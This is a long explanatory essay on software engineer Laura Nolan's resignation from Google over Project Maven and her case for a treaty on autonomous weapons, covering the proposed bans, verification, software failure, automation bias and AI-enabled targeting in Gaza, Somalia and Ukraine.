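# Laura Nolan's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

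## Who Laura Nolan is and how she joined the campaign

Laura Nolan is a software engineer from Dublin who wants governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets and attack without a person ordering each strike. The treaty she supports would ban some of these weapons and require meaningful human control over the rest. Under that requirement, a person would have to understand the weapon, its target and its surroundings well enough, and have enough time and power, to decide for themselves whether to use force. Nolan has argued for the treaty as a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition and of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

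Nolan came to the issue of autonomous weapons through her job at Google. She helped keep the company's large computer systems running until June 2018, when she resigned over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning.

### What Google asked of her

In *Why we must ban autonomous weapons*, a set of slides from June 2020, Nolan recounts that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven by memo in April 2017 to get machine learning into the department quickly. The first task was computer vision, using software to pick out what might matter to an analyst in drone video. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt* describes the aim more bluntly as improving image processing so that the government can identify targets. Google took a contract to work on the project.

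Nolan heard about Maven in late 2017, when few people inside Google knew of it. She was technical lead of a team that ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure. On a visit to San Francisco, another technical lead told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to take part. She told Mozilla (2022), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the job was to build "air gapped" data centres where Google could process classified information. An air gap isolates machines from outside networks, as the host explains in Mozilla's podcast *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), which tells the same story. When Nolan asked why anyone wanted something so complex and expensive, she was told it was for Maven.

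She also describes the job in Stop Killer Robots' *Laura*, an undated profile in her own words, which says Google's cloud platform needed a higher security certification so that Maven could run on Google's machines instead of the Defense Department's. In a 2019 Irish Times interview, *'Killer robots' are not science fiction*, she called the work "underpinnings for a later version of Project Maven", and probably also for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion that Google hoped to win. These accounts are all her recollection, but they agree that Google wanted her to work on the infrastructure underneath Maven.

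Several news reports misstated Nolan's role in Project Maven. Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer* has her "assigned to a US military drone project". My TechDecisions, a trade site, went further in October 2019, reporting that Google had asked her and others to build the system that tells people from objects, though the same article quotes her as saying she was "not directly involved in speeding up the video footage recognition". The BBC's *Artificial intelligence*, a short film with her first on-camera interview after she left Google, loosely describes Maven as the project she was working on.

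Nolan did not think her distance from Maven excused her. In the Stop Killer Robots profile, she called it "kill chain" work, meaning that it was one of the steps from finding a target to attacking it. She was also alarmed by what she had heard of the plans for surveillance. She told Mozilla that the system would follow every individual in an area in close to real time, and that an analyst could click on a house to see a timeline of its inhabitants' dealings with other people. She saw no way to stay at Google and avoid involvement, because an engineer who maintains shared infrastructure maintains it for every customer. "I was contributing to it," she said in the Bend Bulletin's *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018), a reprint of a New York Times feature.

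Sources disagree about how long Nolan had been at Google. Mozilla credits her with nine years. *Laura Nolan*, a speaker biography from USENIX, the computing association that runs conferences for engineers in her field, dates her start to 2013, and a 2017 USENIX biography credits her with four years at the company. The two USENIX biographies agree and were written while she worked there, so about five years is the better figure.

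### The AI principles and her departure

At first Nolan kept quiet about Maven in public, as Google asked, but told senior people that she opposed it. The project leaked inside the company in early 2018. Thousands of employees then signed a letter demanding that Google never build "warfare technology". Nolan was one of them, according to ICRAC's *Laura Nolan*.

Google gave way in part in June 2018, when executives said they would not renew the contract. Days later the company published a set of AI principles with a commitment not to "design or deploy" AI for use in weapons, as Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers* recounts. The coalition applauded, but Nolan objected to what the principles still allowed. She told Mozilla that a weapon is only "the tip of the spear", and that Google wanted the business of providing the extensive surveillance and analysis behind it. The principles,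 as she paraphrases them, ruled out only surveillance projects that violate internationally accepted norms. She says no such norms exist. No treaty covers surveillance, she argues, and in practice the rules are whatever the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) choose to do.

Nolan told The Irish Times that before Google published its AI principles, she had bet that they would make an exception for surveillance and would not clearly exclude Maven. Once they were out, she thought they could be read as putting Maven "perfectly well within scope". This finally made her decide to leave, and she also thought she could speak more freely from outside the company.

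Nolan says she left Google after it had promised to let the contract lapse, because she no longer trusted its leadership on the next one. Similar disputes at Google have continued. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a failed attempt to stop the company from signing a Pentagon AI deal, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported another resignation over military contracts in October 2026.

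### From Maven to autonomous weapons

Stop Killer Robots contacted Nolan after she had spoken to The New York Times for its October 2018 feature on technology workers. The campaign invited her to the United Nations to explain what was wrong with AI weapons, and she told Mozilla that she said yes.

The invitation moved her to a related subject, autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without a specific human command for each attack. *Rise of the killer robots*, an Irish Times interview with Nolan from early 2020, gives the example of the Israeli-built Harpy, which circles in the air until it picks up a radar signal it does not recognise and then strikes. A remotely piloted drone also has no crew on board, but a person watches the video, chooses the target and fires. The difference is who or what chooses the target, so an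 aircraft of the same shape could be either type.

Nolan distinguishes autonomous weapons from ordinary ones by their purpose. Militaries want autonomy for weapons that hunt moving targets beyond the range of human communications. Nobody needs it to hit a building, she told The Irish Times, since an ordinary missile will do. Her article *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* adds that attackers have already hacked remotely operated drones, but that with an autonomous weapon nobody is directly at the controls to notice that its behaviour has changed.

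Maven was an early case of AI-enabled targeting, in which software finds or recommends targets and a person approves them, so it was not an autonomous weapon by this definition. Nolan's *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) discusses a US Army exercise in which software picked out targets and soldiers decided whether to fire. She conceded that such a set-up "may not be quite" what people mean by an autonomous weapon, but called it a significant step towards one. Much of her case depends on it being such a step, because she saw targeting software and its infrastructure first-hand at Google, rather than autonomous weapons.

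### The convention and the two organisations

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty, negotiated in Geneva, with separate protocols that each set rules for one kind of weapon. Nolan described it to The Irish Times as "basically a disarmament club of around 120 states". Members have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and they decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up a new protocol. The campaign's favourite precedent is the protocol against blinding lasers, because states agreed on it before such lasers were widely used. The newspaper dates that ban to 2017, but the correct year is 1995, which is the date given in the speakers' biographies for *How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It’s Time*, a 2019 Stop Killer Robots briefing in Geneva.

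Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012, according to One Zero One's *Laura Nolan, The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2019). It had about 130 member organisations in 60 countries in late 2019. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 301 in 76 countries, with a nine-member steering committee that includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC. The coalition's main aim is still a treaty on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it widened its work to include AI-enabled targeting, which is closer to the kind of system Nolan resigned over.

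ICRAC, a much smaller group of scholars and technologists, formed in 2009 and helped found the coalition. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was its chair in 2019, according to UCD's *Are robots out to get us?* (2019). Two members, Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, publicly challenged Google over Maven in May 2018, while Nolan still worked there. ICRAC's name is easy to confuse with that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body in Geneva, which also wants a treaty but has no part in ICRAC.

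### Her public record

Nolan's advocacy is thickest between late 2018 and 2020:

- November 2018, Geneva: a "tech worker from Dublin" spoke at the coalition's briefing for CCW delegates. This was evidently Nolan, since Stop Killer Robots goes straight on to an article she had just published in the Financial Times, and she has said that a trip to the CCW was her first work for the campaign.
- 2019: she gave a TEDxLiverpool talk, "Why We Must Ban Killer Robots". The date comes from YesPress' *Laura Nolan*, a profile site that is unreliable on other points.
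- August 2019: she published her article for technology workers, which ends with a call for a treaty banning the development and use of autonomous weapons.
- Late summer 2019: she told Benson, in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that these weapons should become taboo in the way chemical and biological weapons are.
- September 2019: The Guardian interviewed her, and the trade press spread her warning that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. By then she had briefed diplomats. DEMM's *Fear of faceless AI* places a briefing at the UN in New York, and quotes her as wanting "any advanced weapons systems" either under meaningful human control or banned.
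- 13 November 2019, Geneva: she spoke for ICRAC at a lunchtime side event of the CCW's annual meeting, beside Bonnie Docherty and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. At that time she also led the campaign's work in Ireland, according to Stop Killer Robots.
- June 2020: she prepared her slides for British Pugwash, the British branch of an international scientists' movement for disarmament. They set moral problems beside technical ones, and the first moral question is whether anyone may delegate the authority to kill to a machine.
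- 14 July 2022: Nolan (2022), in *Killer Robots Considered Harmful*, a keynote at the EuroPython programmers' conference, covered the technology of autonomous weapons and automated targeting, and the debate about both at the UN.
- 22 December 2023: she discussed the Gospel, software that Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza, in Al Jazeera's *Israel’s AI-powered ‘mass assassination factory’* (2023). "Accountability can't be transferred to any software system," she said.

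Nolan seems to have published nothing on weapons in her own name in 2025 or 2026, and ICRAC's undated member page lists her as on sabbatical. Her name appears on two ICRAC texts from 2025, but neither is a statement of her own views. ICRAC's submission to the UN Secretary-General of 11 April 2025, on military AI and international security, which she posted, is a collective document that refers to "our views". *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*, dated 13 May 2025, carries the line "by Laura Nolan", but the speaker introduces himself in the first sentence as Matthew Breay Bolton, a disarmament scholar at Pace University. So it is Bolton (2025) who argues there that diplomats should consider help for victims and the clean-up of damaged environments.

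A byline on ICRAC's site shows who uploaded a text. Nolan's own position is what she has written or said herself. ICRAC's submissions and the coalition's policy papers should be attributed to those organisations, and a UN speech to whoever gave it. Statements in joint interviews also need to be attributed to the right speaker. In the 2019 Irish Times article, it was Sharkey, not Nolan, who said that "all weapons must have meaningful human control" and proposed that a person must decide on the legitimacy of every target.

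## What the treaty would ban and what it would regulate

Nolan's demand sounded stricter in 2019 than it did later. The Guardian's *Ex-Google worker fears 'killer robots' could cause mass atrocities* (2019) reported that she wanted a treaty like the one banning chemical weapons to outlaw all killer robots not guided by a human through remote control. In 2022 she described to Mozilla a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, along with regulation to make sure that states build and operate other weapons with some autonomy safely. A year later, at the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked her whether Stop Killer Robots wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons and hope that other countries followed. She said no, adding that the coalition was "certainly not asking anybody to get rid of their missile defence" and that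 the main question for regulation was whether a weapon should be able to use people as its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that it treats as a match.

This change is mostly in vocabulary. In 2019 the coalition used "fully autonomous weapon" for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, so a ban on such weapons would not cover those under that control. By 2023 Nolan was using "autonomous weapon" for anything that itself decides to use force, and she agreed with the committee's chairman that this includes even an anti-personnel mine. Nobody in the coalition wanted to ban that whole class. Nolan had already told The Guardian that she wanted advanced weapons either kept under meaningful human control or banned.

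Two of her statements do not fit a single rule about control. In January 2020 she told The Irish Times that there should be "a human being that is actively involved in targeting and choosing to strike". Taken literally, this rules out automatic missile defence, where nobody chooses each interception, so she either spoke loosely or has since softened her position. She also told the Lords that weapons that target people are "very dangerous and problematic". The coalition objects to these weapons even when a human controls them. It therefore holds, as she apparently does, both that humans must keep control of all weapons and that machines should not pick out people as targets.

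### The coalition's design

Both rules are in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which the Stop Killer Robots coalition introduced at the Geneva side event where Nolan spoke in November 2019. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch prepared the paper with her law students at Harvard.

The treaty would apply to all weapons that "select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs", where "engage" means attack. The coalition made the scope this wide so that every troubling technology would be examined. The restrictions are narrower and come in three parts.

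- **A general obligation.** States would have to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". The duty applies to conduct, so the drafters do not have to guess what engineers will build next, and it covers police forces as well as armies.
- **Prohibitions.** States could not develop, produce or use weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control. The coalition's examples are systems too complex for their users to understand, including some that rely on machine learning, and systems that can change critical settings without human authorisation. The treaty could also ban weapons that select and attack people, whether or not a human controls them.
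- **Positive obligations.** For every other weapon within the scope, states would have to ensure that soldiers use it only under meaningful human control. The treaty might require operators to understand the weapon before they activate it, set minimum standards of reliability, or limit how long and over what area it operates.

Nolan defended the first part in her 2020 article on "kill webs", writing that the coalition wants human control "as a general obligation, rather than seeking to regulate any specific technology". She was worried about software that recommended targets to soldiers, which a ban on one defined type of robot would not have covered.

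In November 2019, the wording was that the treaty "could" prohibit weapons that target people. Three months later, Docherty (2020), in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper of questions and answers, listed them as one of two main categories that the proposed treaty would prohibit. She bases this prohibition on dignity, because such a weapon represents a person by data such as weight, heat or sound and kills when the data match a profile. She adds that a profile may single out people by age, gender or another social identity, even if nobody intended it to.

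Docherty also argues that regulating some autonomous weapons would not weaken the ban on others, because the positive obligations make no exceptions to the ban. They cover weapons that are acceptable in themselves but that an army could misuse. She adds that a ban on development would not stifle civilian robotics, because it would apply to research only if the resulting technology could serve no purpose except fully autonomous weapons, or if the researchers explicitly intended it for them.

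Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch repeated both prohibitions and the positive obligations to CCW delegates in 2023, in her *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*. Most supporters of a treaty now want the same combination, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Sorting three weapons

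A remotely piloted drone falls outside the treaty's scope because a person, not a sensor, chooses the target. Its status is less clear when software proposes the targets. Nolan wrote about a US Army exercise in which soldiers could launch missiles from a smartphone app and the army boasted of detecting a target and firing on it within 20 seconds. She asked whether an operator can make a sound decision in that time or is only pressing an "I-believe button". A human still formally decides, so the prohibitions would probably not apply. The general obligation covers any use of force, so it might apply, but only if the treaty's members agree that a hurried approval does not count as control.

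A **missile defence system** falls within the treaty's scope because its sensors detect an incoming rocket and it fires without waiting for a person. Docherty concludes that the treaty would be unlikely to restrict Israel's Iron Dome or the US Navy's Phalanx gun, because they work within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings, against munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. Nolan added in the Lords that the operators are on the spot and "can look out the window". She warned against using such systems to draw lessons about weapons that roam and choose their own targets.

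Even these defensive systems don't fully meet the coalition's standard that operators need enough time to deliberate, because a ship's crew under missile attack does not have it. The systems are acceptable because of the narrow limits on what they may shoot at and where. They can also hit the wrong target. Nolan's article for technology workers mentions several friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot missile system. In a note to the transcript, Taniel Yusef, a fellow campaigner who gave evidence beside her, links Phalanx to the destruction of an Iranian airliner during the Iran-Iraq War. That seems to be an error, since the US cruiser Vincennes shot the airliner down with missiles on its captain's orders.

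Nolan gives the example of a drone that targets people by facial recognition. She told Mozilla that Turkey had a small drone with built-in facial recognition and a reputation for autonomous features, and that the recognition is "really not accurate enough for that sort of thing". If the drone attacks whoever its software matches, it falls under the ban on targeting people, even with human supervision.

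Without that ban, the result is less clear. A commander who loads one named person's face and confines the drone to one street for ten minutes could argue that a human chose the target and the software merely found it. A face identifies the target more specifically than any heat signature could. Peter Asaro made the moral argument against such an attack for ICRAC at the UN in May 2025, in a speech collected in ICRAC's *Statements* (2025). He said that to build a profile of a person for a machine to attack is to "pre-authorize" the judgement to take a life. He would let regulated weapons attack tanks autonomously, and he accepts that people inside may die, because the purpose is to remove a military threat and the people are not the target.

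It is also hard to decide how the treaty should treat weapons that use machine learning. Docherty's companion paper gives weapons "that apply force based on machine learning" as an example of systems too complex to understand. Read broadly, this would ban an anti-tank drone with a trained image recogniser, a weapon that Asaro's position seems to allow. Negotiators would have to decide whether the problem is machine learning itself or only the unpredictable behaviour it may cause.

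### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States opposed any new treaty in 2019, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to the coalition's account of that November's CCW meeting (Wareham and Kantack, 2020, *Report on Activities*). That law, international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also forbids attacks that would do civilians excessive harm for the military advantage expected, a test known as proportionality. The United States has also said that autonomous weapons might comply better than people do, by identifying civilians more accurately (reported in Bergstrom, 2019, *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*).

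Docherty replies that the drafters wrote these rules for humans and could not have foreseen fully autonomous weapons. A treaty would give states one interpretation in place of many. It would also cover weapons development and production, as well as policing, which the laws of war do not govern.

The Lords committee was discussing draft articles, endorsed by Britain, that interpret existing law for autonomous weapons. One article requires a commander to anticipate whether the collateral damage from an attack will be excessive. Nolan said nobody can make that forecast for an autonomous weapon, because the commander does not control the exact target, time or place. The weapon cannot make the judgment either, because the military value of a target depends on the wider strategy and the weapon has only its sensor data.

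This reply is strong for a weapon that searches a large area for hours, but much weaker for one that operates for a few minutes over empty desert, though the coalition would regulate that kind of use rather than ban it. Better software would not resolve the point about military value unless it also had access to the commander's plans. Lord Houghton of Richmond suggested that more decisions may become safe to delegate as the technology improves, and nothing Nolan said rules that out for simpler judgements.

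The ban on targeting people needs a different defence. Soldiers in combat are lawful targets, and Asaro concedes that one could argue infantry are military objects just as tanks are. The coalition makes a moral case for changing the law on this point.

### Checking compliance, and the chemical weapons comparison

A treaty on autonomy must also account for software, which can determine whether the same aircraft is legal or illegal. Yusef quoted Alain Tremblay, speaking for the arms industry, as saying that restrictions on a weapon are "a client decision". If a client is comfortable with a machine that finds and attacks targets by itself, he said, "it can do that". An inspector who saw the weapon in its restricted setting would learn little about how it might be set the next day. Yusef added that a weapon that updates in the field is, after a certain point, no longer the weapon the lawyers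 reviewed.

The coalition has said little about how the treaty would be enforced. *Key Elements* calls for reporting requirements and for "detailed verification measures or cooperative compliance mechanisms", but does not describe how they would work. Docherty's companion paper adds only criminal penalties in national law.

The comparison with chemical weapons is weakest on verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Members declare their stockpiles and production plants, and inspectors check the declarations, watch the weapons being destroyed and visit ordinary chemical factories. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another's territory. All of this depends on physical things that inspectors can count, seal and sample, whereas targeting software takes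 up no space and an army can copy or replace it overnight.

The comparison fits better in other respects. Many dangerous chemicals have peaceful uses, so the convention defines a chemical weapon largely by the purpose for which a substance is held. Docherty treats research on autonomy in much the same way. She also notes that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all ban things that escape human control once released or placed. But the chemical ban has no tier of permitted weapons, and Nolan has clearly said since at least 2023 that a treaty on autonomous weapons should have one.

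A more workable model is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which has no standing inspectorate and relies on members' annual reports and on questions to states under suspicion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require armies to record who activated a weapon, for how long, over what area and against which types of target. Investigators could request these records after a suspicious strike, though the records would not expose a determined cheat. The limits on time, area and target are also easier to check than the inner workings of a program.

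### If the major powers stay out

Lisa Bergstrom supports a treaty but doubts that one without the major military powers would achieve much. She writes that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions created a powerful stigma even though the United States and Russia never joined, but that armies all over the world had used those weapons for decades. She expected, by contrast, that only the most advanced militaries would have autonomous weapons for some time, so a treaty without them would leave out nearly everyone it was meant to restrain. She would prefer a more modest treaty that they accept. A US report covered in the Law Society Gazette's *Killer robots get go-ahead in US report* warned that Russia and China were unlikely to respect any treaty.

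Nolan told Benson that autonomous weapons offer no lasting strategic advantage, because "they would soon be developed by or sold to a plethora of nations", as happened with drones. If she is right, a treaty would bind many states that might otherwise buy them, and the major powers would have their own reason to want limits. The Irish Times reported in 2020 that the Harpy had been sold to several countries, which supports her argument.

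When Lord Hamilton asked whether a treaty without Russia could be viable, Yusef said yes. She argued that states make law to set a standard, and that nobody can accuse a country of breaking a law that does not exist. Wareham gave Benson the example of the United States, which had largely given up landmines without signing the treaty against them. But that kind of restraint can fade. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all members of the Mine Ban Treaty, decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

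Nolan also argues that "not everything has to be written in stone to be effective". She told Mozilla that there is a very strong moral norm against using nuclear weapons even though several states have them, and she hoped that, alongside the treaty, people would consider the moral drawbacks of weapons that target people. The example supports the claim that a norm can restrain states that keep a weapon. It does not show that a treaty produces the norm, since the nuclear powers have refused to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and their restraint began decades before it. Fear of retaliation also explains some of that restraint, and that fear may not carry over to small drones. Everyone would know if a state had used a nuclear weapon, while the survivors of a drone strike may have no way to tell whether a person or a program chose them as targets. A norm against autonomous attacks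 would therefore depend on the same records of human decisions that a treaty would need for verification.

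## What meaningful human control requires, and the technical case for it

Nolan spent years keeping large computer systems running, and her technical case against autonomous weapons is based on how such systems fail. She made it in her August 2019 article for technology workers, and some parts have held up better than others.

### Why she does not trust the software

Nolan writes that all software has bugs and that testing cannot find every one. A program's state is the set of values its variables hold at a given moment, and each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. Thirty on/off variables allow 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion. A machine that checked a thousand combinations a second would finish in about twelve days. With sixty variables it would need more than 36 million years, and real programs have far more than sixty. Engineers work around this by testing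 from a freshly started, predictable state, but they learn much less this way about a program that has been running for hours.

On its own, this argument would also count against airliners, which run on software that nobody can test exhaustively. Nolan accepts that engineers have methods for building safety-critical programs. But those methods work best when engineers can specify exactly what the program must do, and nobody can write down how a civilian appears on camera in every light, posture and kind of clothing.

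A system can also fail without any bug. In June 2023, Nolan gave the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee an example she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A navy pilot on a training exercise selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft had a simple automatic system that switched to another firing tube if it detected a blockage, so it launched a live missile. The system worked as its designers intended, but it had no way to detect that this was an exercise.

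Nolan adds that any computer system can be hacked, and that an autonomous weapon has no operator to notice if it has been. This is true, but autonomy also removes one method of attack, because an enemy cannot hijack or jam a radio link that a drone does not use. That is one reason armies want autonomy. The attacker would have to tamper with the weapon before launch or deceive its sensors, but without a link, the operator could not call the weapon off.

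Deceiving the sensors may be easier. Nolan wrote that people can fool both computer vision and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and that AI does badly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), in the version carried by Air Force Times, cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. Bloomberg published those data in 2024, so current models may do better. But a Ukrainian developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting still catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

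Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, went further in an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She said that AI fails in situations it was not trained on, which are common in war, and that accuracy of 30 to 60% is little different from indiscriminate targeting. Her range resembles the old Maven figures, but it does not measure wrongful attacks, since overlooking a tank also counts as an error even though no one is hit.

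Nolan's comparison with driverless cars is out of date. In early 2020 she told The Irish Times that nobody knew whether engineers would ever make them good enough for public roads. Waymo now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities and says its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Autonomy can evidently work in a messy public setting if a company has years to find faults on the streets where its cars will operate. Armies cannot test weapons this way because, as Nolan said in the same interview, there is no "war scenario on demand". She also told the Lords that large combat datasets hardly exist. Enemies will also try to deceive an autonomous weapon, whereas other drivers do not usually try to deceive a taxi.

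She also wrote in 2019 that explainable AI, the attempt to show people why a model reached its answer, had made no real progress. That is out of date, because in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps behind a model's answers. But they got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the analysis took far longer than a soldier has to approve a strike.

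### Why a person's approval is not enough

Armed forces often answer these worries by promising that a person will approve each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nolan's main evidence that such approval may not be enough is Project Convergence, the 2020 US Army exercise with the smartphone app and the 20-second strikes.

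Besides the time pressure, Nolan objected that an organisation trying to cut the seconds between finding a threat and destroying it may not reward the soldier who stops to check, and that a phone screen shows very little of what surrounds a target. She found nothing in the public reporting about how the army had designed these screens, or whether it taught soldiers where the software goes wrong. The army praised plug-and-play connections that avoided "time-consuming safety recertifications", although a Pentagon advisory board had recommended testing AI systems for a well-defined use. Nolan was working from press reports, so the army may have done more than it described.

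More time would not solve the whole problem, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there is reason to doubt it. Nolan knew about this bias, but she told the Lords that the week before she had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a change from a poor ChatGPT review. Researchers have some ways to reduce the bias, but she called eliminating it "probably a pipe dream". She added that people are very poor at supervising a machine that is usually right, because the work is so boring. Making the software more reliable may therefore make human supervision worse. Nolan said people do better when they stay actively involved.

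Nolan's military example is the Patriot air defence system. She says investigators have cited operators' overconfidence as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents, which she places in "the Gulf War". The best-known cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That March, a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also found faults in the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, so automation bias was one cause among several.

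### The conditions for control

Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute. Nolan's objections imply four conditions for it.

A person exercising meaningful control needs enough time to question the choice of target. They need to know what is around the target and what the attack is supposed to achieve, and they need to understand the system well enough to know when to doubt it. They must also be able to refuse, which requires a working means of stopping the attack and superiors who will not punish them for using it.

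In her profile for Stop Killer Robots, Nolan gives a civilian example of what happens without the last two. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Local postmasters could not inspect or correct the transactions, and many faced legal action over the shortfalls.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) offered CCW delegates a similar standard, under which a person must understand the context and have the "cognitive and physical capacity to critically engage" with what a system suggests. It warned that without a clear standard, states would adopt "nominal" control that makes a weapon look lawful without acting as a safeguard.

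None of these conditions includes a numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of seconds per target. An army could still test them by slipping known false targets into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. The approval rate alone would not show much. Operators may approve nearly everything because the software is nearly always right.

If a weapon attacks without a person approving each attack, a person can control it only in advance. Nolan told the Lords that she welcomed limits on the time and area in which such a weapon operates, and on its target profile. She would also ask whether it will be used in a city or far from civilians, and whether those conditions match its test conditions.

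Nolan wants human control to be a general obligation because she expects any rule about one technology to miss something. The meaning of "artificial intelligence" has shifted repeatedly during her career, and she told the Lords that policy should not need rewriting every ten or twenty years. The Harpy drone hardly uses AI, and the system that launched the live missile was even simpler. But a general obligation leaves more room for argument about what complies.

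### Software that recommends targets

The same conditions apply to AI-enabled targeting, including the Gospel, or Habsora, the Israeli software that Nolan discussed with Al Jazeera in 2023. It recommends targets faster than a team of people could. Common Dreams quotes a source who said that Israel at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, before such systems greatly increased the rate. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, casts doubt on whether Israel's software was as sophisticated or autonomous as the press described. Nolan's objection would apply even to crude software, because it too can produce more targets than people have time to check.

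ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) makes the fullest case against such systems. To train the software, someone has to label people and their habits under vague headings such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group. If it is unclear who belongs to the group, a model can apply the label consistently and still pick out civilians. ICRAC also objects that armies used to identify threats by what people were visibly doing, but now "discover" them in mass surveillance data. It adds that old data may not predict behaviour in a changing war.

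ICRAC calls the military's reasoning about speed circular. Each side says it must produce targets faster because others are doing so, yet ICRAC considers the link between speed and winning a war "questionable at best". It concludes that armies must not use AI in targeting insofar as this proves contrary to international law. Nolan has asked for human control over such software but has not called for this prohibition in her own name.

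People can catch a model's mistakes when they have time to check its output. Khlaaf described an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model confused a "payment" with a "payload" and people ended up on a target list, but someone caught the mistake.

### The argument that automation spares civilians

Supporters of military AI think critics hold machines to a standard that soldiers do not meet. In *Lethal Autonomous Robots*, a talk at UNSW Sydney, Arkin considers whether robots could make war safer for civilians. He has long argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act out of fear or revenge. Heller (2023) makes the strongest version of this argument in the Harvard National Security Journal. He says critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human, when real soldiers are biased, frightened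 and often irrational. He lists precision among the advantages that lead states to develop the weapons.

In the abstract of her 2022 keynote, Nolan acknowledges the argument that automation can improve precision and reduce civilian casualties, but points to the poor record of highly automated systems in complex, high-stakes situations. She told the Lords that she would accept autonomy where there is no alternative, the benefit is worth it and the risks are manageable. She said a column of tanks does not meet that test because a commander would rather wait until it is in a ravine.

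Two further points weaken the precision argument. Precision helps little if the target list contains errors, because a missile can land exactly where its users aimed and still destroy the wrong building. And even if automation halves the rate of wrongful strikes, an army that carries out ten times as many strikes will carry out five times as many wrongful ones.

There is little evidence from actual use. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm increased after that, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, and the US had loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017, so the increase may have had other causes.

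Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software found a real vehicle and people wrongly took it for a threat.

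### Autonomous killings in Ukraine

In 2020 Nolan called accidents that kill civilians "almost certain". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two attacks that help test her warnings.

In 2024 ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A person chose the area, but the software chose which people to attack within it. Nothing in this account suggests that the drones malfunctioned. The proposed ban on targeting people is meant to stop this practice.

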